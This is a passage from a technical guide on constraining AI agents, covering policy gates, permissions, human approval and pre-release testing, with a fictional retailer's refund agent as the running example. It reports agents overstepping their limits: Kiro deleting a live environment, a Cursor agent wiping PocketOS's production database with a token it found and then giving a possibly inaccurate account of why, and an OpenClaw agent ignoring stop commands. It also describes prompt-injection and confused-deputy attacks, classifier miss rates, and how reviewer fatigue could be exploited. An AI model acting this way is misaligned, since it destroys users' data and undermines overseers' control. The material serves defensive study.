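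Jing tested the prompt-only approach by instructing three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then having them judge 150 proposed actions five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous ones. That figure is harsh because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. One model asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions and never refused outright, so it scored as permitting everything. The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, since even with the randomness setting at zero, all five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

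*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reviews 81 incidents and finds that in 45 of them, control failed through the same means that people used to instruct the agent. It also reports that Snapchat's My AI wrongly told a user that it could not see their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. Reviewers should therefore inspect an agent's credentials to learn what it can reach, instead of asking it.

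### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines how agents behave when only instructions restrain them. Its 286 tasks are variations on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, with changes to the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

Each task had a contract listing the user's instruction, the results that counted as finishing, and the actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

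The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. The agent could always finish its task without them, and it could ask a simulated user for guidance. The simulated user refused unauthorised proposals but never volunteered what the limits were. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) ran each of the 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and on a sample of 100 runs it agreed with a human checker 97% of the time about whether the agent had overstepped.

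Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. The study also compared the rate under different conditions:

| Condition | Runs beyond authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Malicious instruction planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure, with no attacker | 23.5% |
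| Overstepping would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps was not statistically significant, but the difference between attacks and ordinary pressure was. A retailer that defends its agent only against attackers would therefore miss much of the problem. The lower rate among agents that asked first is encouraging, and held up after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task. But the researchers did not assign agents to ask, so a general tendency to be careful could explain both the asking and the lower rate.

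Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost the same as the overall rate, so finishing a task was not evidence that an agent had stayed within its limits. A manager who checked only whether customers received their refunds would not notice the overstepping.

The tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% rate is not an estimate for everyday work. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract. The tasks were short, and longer jobs might produce a different rate.

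Ordinary permissions would have stopped some of these oversteps. In the compilation case, a credential that could read the forum but not post to it would have been enough. In another run, the user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Limiting its file access to the workspace would have prevented that. Permissions are less useful when the right and wrong actions look alike, as when an agent may delete some emails but not others. The gate can hold those deletions for the user to review, but it cannot determine which emails the user wants to keep.

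### Separating the planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing's main experiment, published in September 2026, measured how much protection comes from enforcing rules outside the model. In its design, a planner proposes actions, a policy gate checks them against its rules, an executor runs only what the gate has permitted, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate, its rules and the log are kept where the agent cannot change them. If an action needs a person's approval and nobody responds in time, the gate refuses it.

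The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the checks, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. The main measure covers the 117 bypass attempts that could have run.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
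| Simple policy gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a program can change, whatever command it uses. Adding one stopped three quarters of the attacks that the four roles had let through, which was about a quarter of the total fall in successful attacks. The sandbox helps because it limits what a request can do even when the gate, which has to interpret the request, gets it wrong.

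The sandbox wrongly refused these tasks because its rules conflicted with the gate's. The gate allowed work in both the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox let programs write only in the session's working directory. The gate refused no legitimate tasks. Engineers could avoid the conflict by generating both sets of rules from one list. The 11.1% rate is based on six tasks out of 54, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

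The fall from 98.3% to 7.7% needs some caution. The first figure is for a system with no defences. Jing, an independent researcher, built both the defences and the attacks and ran them on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect, but the model had predicted none of those five, so the close match in the totals is partly luck.

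Jing ran the same attacks with and without the sandbox, which provides better evidence that it works. Removing it changed 45 of 88 attacks from refused to executed, and none from executed to refused. The real sandbox blocked writing outside the permitted area but allowed one deletion there, so testers should check deletions separately.

Running the benchmark also exposed four bugs that no design review had found. One was the log that lost records. In another, the gate checked the description of an action but not the file to be run, so somebody could replace the file after approval. Jing had the executor check the file just before running it, which raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A third bug let the agent reuse an old approval. The fourth made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, and went unnoticed for a while because the refusals looked like strictness.

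The refund agent is easier to protect than the agents in this experiment, which could propose arbitrary commands. Its refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and a gate can compare a $40 refund with a $100 limit without interpreting anything. That is another reason to give an agent a few narrow tools.

### The confused deputy

A gate that checks the agent's permissions correctly but doesn't check who is making the request can still allow theft. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Someone with less authority than a trusted program gets the program to use its authority for them.

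In the agencies' procurement scenario, for example, an attacker who cannot approve payments directly takes over a minor tool and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to approve them. The organisation had given the agent broad access to reduce friction, and had evaluated its permissions only when first deploying it.

An employee can do the same thing. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete those logs, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes them.

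Relying on the model to judge who is entitled to what is a weak defence. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with requests that claimed authority the user had not given. On average, agents acted on 40.3% of requests that named a family or household member as the sender. The rate was similar for other senders, so the sender's identity apparently had little effect.

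A better defence is for the gate to check both that the agent is allowed to take the action and that the person is allowed to request it. The refund agent may be able to read every order, but while it works for Maria it can read only hers. A shop assistant who cannot authorise a bulk refund cannot get one through the agent either. This keeps Maria from using the agent to collect somebody else's refund, though she can still lie about her own kettle.

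The gate has to check both permissions on every call, because they can change while the agent is running. Suppose the agent starts at eight with permission to issue refunds, and the security team suspends refunds at ten after noticing fraud. If the agent's software saved the permission at start-up, it will keep issuing refunds until someone restarts it. The daily total also changes with every refund, so a check at start-up cannot enforce a daily limit. The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authority for each request.

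### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's account of the report, these people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in two outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

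Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that a manual action or any other developer tool could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

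The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, but it does not deny in its statements that Kiro deleted the environment. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which allowed more than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role. It is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. However, most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault, so an overly broad role is more dangerous when an agent uses it.

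The harm would not have occurred if Kiro had had its own role without permission to delete production environments, because a deletion would then have required someone else's credential. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also blamed user error for one of its retail outages in which it acknowledged that AI was involved.

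### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent using the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In nine seconds, a single command removed the live data and the backups stored with it. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

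Published accounts differ on which credential the agent used. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) says the agent found an AWS key. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs says it "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which makes the access sound intentional. Crane says the agent found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task, and that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains.

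Railway's version supports Crane's. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the agent used a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and "account-scoped", meaning that it worked for everything in the account. Crane and Railway were blaming each other at the time, so the facts they agree on are probably right. PocketOS had made the token for managing domains and had not given it to the agent for this task.

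Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, or even one environment, but admits that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limited where a token worked, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production database. The only option Abdelwahab lists with detailed permissions of the kind Crane wanted was meant for outside apps.

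A token that could only change domains would therefore have prevented the harm. A token restricted to staging would also have protected the live data, but PocketOS could not have managed its live domains with it. It would also have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it, or if the agent had been unable to read files unrelated to its task.

A policy gate on Cursor's tools might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway's API. A gate protects a system only if the agent has no way around it. The agent also had instructions that failed to stop it. Crane says its rules forbade destructive commands unless the user had asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be inaccurate, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour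 that doesn't reflect the actual cause.

Railway could also have made the deletion reversible. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that deletion through the API was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane's company first restored a three-month-old backup, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data.

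### What tight permissions cost

Tight permissions block some legitimate work. If the refund agent's rules conflicted as badly as those in Jing's experiment, the system would refuse about 550 of its 5,000 legitimate refunds a month, leaving staff to handle them. Broad permission categories block even more legitimate work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 that serve the user's goals and seven that overreach. Spending, sending and deleting each include both kinds, so a rule that blocks all spending also stops purchases the user needs. The retailer can hold doubtful actions for approval instead of refusing them, but that takes up reviewers' attention.

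Rules also need upkeep because every new tool, refund limit or product line may require a change. Somebody has to compare the registry with the agents actually running. Neglected permissions can become too loose as well as too tight. The agencies warn that an agent may gain more access than intended if its list of allowed resources is incomplete or out of date.

The gate adds little expense or delay. Jing's gate uses no model and took a few milliseconds per decision while its log was short. The prompt-only models averaged $0.22 per decision, which would be $1,100 a month for 5,000 refunds. When Jing's log reached 50,000 entries, looking up a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, but a change to the search method cut this to under one millisecond. A busy agent would log that many entries within a month or two.

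The most serious drawback is that people get around the restrictions. Each time the gate blocks a legitimate action, an engineer has a reason to widen the agent's access and a customer waiting. Nobody sees the risk from the extra access until something goes wrong. The fictional procurement agent had broad access because its owners wanted less friction, and PocketOS had an account-wide token because that was the easiest kind to create.

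Users seem to mind overreach more than interruptions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user complaints and found 276 about agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking, against 81 about agents that asked for permission or input unnecessarily. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so the ratio exaggerates the difference, but it still gives the retailer some reason to start with narrow access.

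To keep the agent's access narrow, the retailer should make narrow access the easiest kind to get. New credentials could allow only one operation at first, and the team could review refusals every week. If the gate keeps rejecting refunds because they include postage, for instance, engineers can correct the postage rule without changing the other limits. Extra access should expire by default. During a weekend recall, finance could let the agent propose bulk refunds for that product for two hours, and nobody would have to remember to remove the permission on Monday.

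## Human approval of individual actions

The policy gate holds some of the refund agent's proposals until a person approves or rejects them. This suits actions that are worth allowing but too risky to run unchecked. It works only if the reviewer can tell bad requests from good ones and is still paying attention when a bad one arrives.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a customer named David reports that his $300 coffee machine stopped working after a week, and the agent proposes a full refund. The gate holds the call because the refund is over the $100 limit. The agent's software saves the conversation, the proposed call and the steps already taken, then halts the run. The supervisor can answer in five minutes or the next morning, and the agent cannot pay David in the meantime.

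The supervisor then receives a request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that such a request identify who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why software could not decide, what is paused and what will restart it. For David, the evidence includes the price he paid, his earlier refunds and whether the machine has come back. The gate takes these facts from the retailer's own records, as it did for Maria's kettle.

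If the supervisor approves, the approval covers one payment of $300 for that order. The executor enforces this limit as it did for Maria's refund. It should also check that the facts haven't changed, since a colleague may have refunded David by phone overnight. If nobody answers within a set time, the request lapses and staff take over the case.

The approval process also needs rules for what happens after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. The refund agent might respond to a refusal by proposing three refunds of $100, none of which needs approval. The gate should add up the refunds on each order and, after a refusal, block further refunds on that order until staff reopen it.

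Some coding tools also let the user approve a kind of action for a whole session or longer. This changes the agent's permissions, and the user makes the change in the middle of a task, when they want to get on with the work. If the supervisor approved David's refund by clicking "always allow", nobody would review the next large one.

Approval is also the wrong response when a customer's request is unclear. Song distinguishes escalating a decision to a person from asking the customer for clarification. If a customer who bought two coffee machines reports that one is broken, the agent should ask which one, because a supervisor could only approve the agent's guess.

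### What the reviewer needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give a reviewer better information. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

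Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
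| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had only 12 requests to judge and half were violations. A reviewer who sees one bad refund a month may well do worse.

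Software also has to work out the combined effect before showing it. In a separate test, the monitor that traced which files came from which flagged 89% of 120 violations. The refund agent needs something simpler, a screen that shows the number of orders and the total amount for a bulk refund, as the hazard analysis required.

### Who decides when to ask

The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises. An agent that has misunderstood a refund request probably won't flag it for approval, and an attacker who can plant "refund this order" in text the agent reads can also plant "no approval needed".

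Models also differ widely in when they ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its decisions to a person. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two models it was above 100%, meaning that they would usually escalate even when the prediction was certain to be right. A retailer that swapped one model for another could therefore unintentionally change how often its agent asked.

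The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Training helped one small model a great deal. It made the right choice almost every time when the prompt included its accuracy and how serious an error would be, but only about 84% of the time when the accuracy was missing. Somebody still has to measure the accuracy and decide how serious errors are. The agent can reasonably ask for approval more often than the rules require, but it should not be able to ask less often.

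### A rule for when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that an action does harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the retailer pays *c* and still loses *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) on average from the errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

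*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for checking figures that software has read from financial documents.

Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of errors and a review costs $2, which is two minutes of work at $60 an hour. With the expected losses from the design review, the rule gives these answers:

| Action | Expected loss | Loss prevented by review | Ask? |
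|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, 0.5% chance of error | $0.20 | $0.12 | No |
| Bulk refund, 0.01% chance of a $5 million error | $500 | $300 | Yes |
| Bulk refund capped at $8,000, 0.01% chance | $0.80 | $0.48 | No |
| Bulk refund capped at $8,000, 0.1% chance | $8 | $4.80 | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in *p*. When the decision depends on a guess about *p*, asking for approval is the sensible default, especially for an action the retailer takes only ten times a year.

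Under this rule, the $100 limit may also be too low. At a 0.5% chance of error, a refund would not be worth reviewing until it reached about $667. Reviewing a $100 refund pays for itself only if at least 3.3% of refunds that size go wrong, or if a mistake costs more than the refund. Dishonest customers may well aim for larger sums, but the retailer should check this in its own records.

### What the rule leaves out

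The rule doesn't account for losses that the retailer could not survive, so an action that could bankrupt it should need approval even if the estimated chance of bankruptcy is tiny.

It also doesn't count the harm reviewers do when they refuse good requests, as Hossain's volunteers did 8% to 14% of the time. A customer with a broken coffee machine may not come back after a refusal. Review also causes delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats a reviewer's time as having a congestion cost, because each extra minute on one task makes the others wait. When the reviewer has almost no spare time, a few more requests can make the queue much longer, so *c* rises with the number of requests.

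Errors can share a cause. If a revised prompt leads an agent to propose 2,000 wrong refunds, a supervisor who notices the pattern at the third one can stop the rest, so that review is worth far more than its value under the formula. But a supervisor who misreads the policy in the same way as the agent will approve all 2,000.

In a long task, the timing of the review also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks partway through a task to minimise the total time spent confirming and redoing work. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with these checks than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks. In a recall, finance should see the filter before the agent drafts 400 emails based on it. The model considers only time and assumes that people can redo the work, so it is no guide to payments or deletions,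 which need a check beforehand.

Finally, the rule treats *d* as fixed, although it depends on how much else the reviewer has to approve.

### The limit of attention

Handling 10,000 approvals a month at two minutes each takes 333 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. If the retailer has one supervisor who works 160 hours a month and does nothing else, each request gets 58 seconds. Reviewing all 5,000 small refunds would cost $10,000 a month and prevent about $600 of losses.

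*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation adds reviewers, slows the system down or pauses less important agents. Without such a limit, reviewers with too many requests have to read less of each one.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is a reviewer's loss of care after many requests. Automation bias is a tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. Both lower *d*, and they look the same from the outside because the reviewer keeps clicking "approve" in either case.

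In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do not accept every kind of request as readily. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, or users may have stronger opinions about plans.

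In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary developers. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, these rates are far below the 60% assumed above. At 13.6%, a $2 review is worth its cost only if the expected loss is above about $15, and at 5% only if it is above $40. The uncapped bulk refund is still well worth reviewing, but at these rates review would prevent $25 to $68 of the $500 expected loss, instead of $300.

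Reviewers can't reliably tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks and missed 43, and in 34 of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The programmers were judging finished work, which takes longer than approving one action, but a passed automatic check on a refund request could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

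In one experiment, showing people fewer prompts did not improve their review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three arrangements among 113 people from outside the software industry. Those who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the prompts for actions beyond the agent's task. Those who had a model handle the routine actions and ask about the rest approved 46%. Those who wrote their own rules in advance approved 67%, although they saw only about 11 prompts. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The 67% is also hard to compare because the last group saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and those who objected most could have chosen "never". However, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision.

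People who tire of prompts may turn them off. Automatic approval was on in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

More review could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system escalated every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it escalated only the riskiest 72%. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue and does not measure it in real reviewers. It also suggests an attack in which a fraudster sends in dozens of ordinary claims that need review, then a false one once the supervisor is tired.

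Human supervision still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who watched an agent use websites were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

The retailer can measure *d* itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the approval queue and recording how many the reviewers catch. For example, the retailer could add refunds for goods that never came back, with payment disabled. This also gives supervisors practice at finding errors. Dissanayake's programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, although practice with the tool may explain some of the improvement.

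### How Summer Yue's agent lost its approval rule

Human approval works only if the reviewer receives the request before the agent acts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting Summer Yue's email before she had received any request, although she had told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, including this instruction.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old mail in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Goldman (2026), reporting for Fortune, writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The lower figure fits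 the screenshot better, because one command excluded emails on a "keep list".

Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older text with a summary when a long job fills the model's context (the limited amount of text it can read at once). The summary apparently kept the task of clearing the inbox but omitted the condition that the agent must wait. Her test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful use there had not tested it.

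This is her own diagnosis, and part of it may be wrong. Either way, an approval rule that exists only in an agent's context is fragile because it is just more text in the model's input. A summary can omit it, later messages can outweigh it, and a planted instruction can contradict it.

A policy gate in front of the mail server would have enforced the rule outside the agent. The agent could still have lost the instruction and proposed a deletion, but the gate would have held the first one and sent Yue an approval request before any email was deleted. The control for stopping an agent should also sit outside it. Yue's messages reached the agent as more text, whereas revoking its access to the mail server would have worked regardless of how it processed them. Supervisors at the retailer need a similar way to revoke the refund agent's credentials.

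### How automated approvers decide

An automated approver is a program, often a second AI model, that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic has described one in detail, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Fixed rules first allow edits inside the user's project and actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully.

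The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always distinguish details the agent looked up from details it invented.

Anthropic's March tests show what the second stage gains and loses:

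| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

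In the August experiment, the classifier reviewed the same dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%). Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only six that it allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

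Results from real use are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These figures support automated review of routine coding well. They are less relevant to refunds, where a dangerous request can look identical to a legitimate one. A classifier that reads only David's messages and the proposed payment cannot determine whether his coffee machine came back. The retailer should first check its warehouse records with ordinary software, then use a model for questions the records can't answer, such as whether a complaint makes sense.

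Even when an automated approver escalates the right actions, the person reviewing them may approve them. In the experiment with 113 people, the model handled routine actions and escalated all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of those prompts.

### When agents approve one another

Two automated approvers provide less protection than they appear to when they make the same mistakes. If each misses 17% of dangerous actions, both will miss only about 3% if their errors are independent, but 17% if they fail on the same cases. Two copies of one model reading the same conversation are likely to be closer to 17%.

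It can also become unclear who authorised a task when one agent delegates it to another, because the second agent receives the instruction where a user's request would normally appear. Anthropic found that a classifier watching only the second agent would therefore treat the task as fully authorised. Auto mode checks the task at the handover, when it can still be identified as coming from the first agent rather than the user, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back.

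The retailer could have the same problem if the refund agent asked a "supervisor agent" to approve a bulk refund. The supervisor might read a persuasive summary and agree, and the log would contain two approvals although nobody had checked the orders. The gate should accept approvals only from approvers that the retailer has listed, and the refund agent should not be able to create an approver. An automated approver should get its facts directly from the records and preferably use a different model from the refund agent. Under those conditions, the agencies' proposal to let several agents approve moderate-stakes actions seems reasonable.

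### How much human approval to require

CoSAI objects to having people approve every action, partly because of approval fatigue, and calls the result "security theater". The six agencies still want organisations to require human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed it.

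CoSAI and the agencies disagree mainly about how many actions count as high-impact. CoSAI would keep human review for high-risk events, and the agencies do not ask for approval of every minor step.

The evidence supports CoSAI's position on routine approvals. Reviewers who refuse only one dangerous command in seven are a weak safeguard, and reviewing 5,000 small refunds costs far more than it saves. But none of these experiments tested a finance officer who approves ten bulk refunds a year and sees the order count and total on the screen. Even Anthropic, which has more reason than most to favour automation, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The agencies' rule therefore seems right for bulk refunds, and some laws may require human oversight in any case.

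However, the agencies' rule is not enough by itself. A finance officer can approve the wrong filter, so the $8,000 cap and the check on batch numbers must still apply after approval. The same goes for larger single refunds. If supervisors keep missing the errors that the retailer plants in their queue, asking them more often will not help, and it would be better to tighten the limits on what the agent can pay.

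## Testing an agent before release

Supervisors miss some errors during review, and small refunds go through without review. The retailer therefore has to find out before release how often the finished agent makes mistakes and whether its limits work. Testers record the results in an evidence file, which goes to the release authority.

### The evidence file

An evidence file covers one exact version of the agent, as listed in its release manifest. For the refund agent, it should show:

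- how often the agent pays the right refund to the right customer
- how often it takes or proposes a harmful action, such as refunding an order that nobody returned
- how often instructions planted in messages or order notes succeed
- what it does when a tool fails
- whether staff can stop it and restore an earlier version
- what nobody tested

Testers should count harmful proposals separately from harmful actions that took effect. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a coding agent that reads a planted instruction to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may attempt both, but the code repository's rules can keep the change out of production. Suppose the refund agent proposes 40 overpayments in 3,000 test conversations, and the policy gate blocks them all. The retailer has lost nothing, but it now knows that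 it relies heavily on the gate to prevent overpayments.

The release authority can use the list of what nobody tested to set narrower conditions. For example, if testers used only typed English messages, the sign-off could exclude photographs and other languages until someone has tested them.

### Testing the model and testing the whole agent

A model test sends prompts to the model and scores its answers. It helps a retailer choose a model supplier, but it can't show whether the refund tool rejects a wrong amount or whether the prompt explains the returns policy clearly. To check those things, testers have to run the whole agent with the same prompt, memory, tools and policy gate it will use with customers.

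Testers run the agent in the sandbox planned at the design review, which simulates the shop. The agent's test credentials should carry the same permissions as the live ones. If testers use an administrator's credentials for convenience, they won't discover whether the live credentials block legitimate postage refunds or allow changes to bank details.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend drawing test scenarios from the threat model and varying how independently the agent acts, which tools it has and whether other agents are present. At the retailer, testers could put the planted delivery note from the design review into the order database and check whether the agent acts on it.

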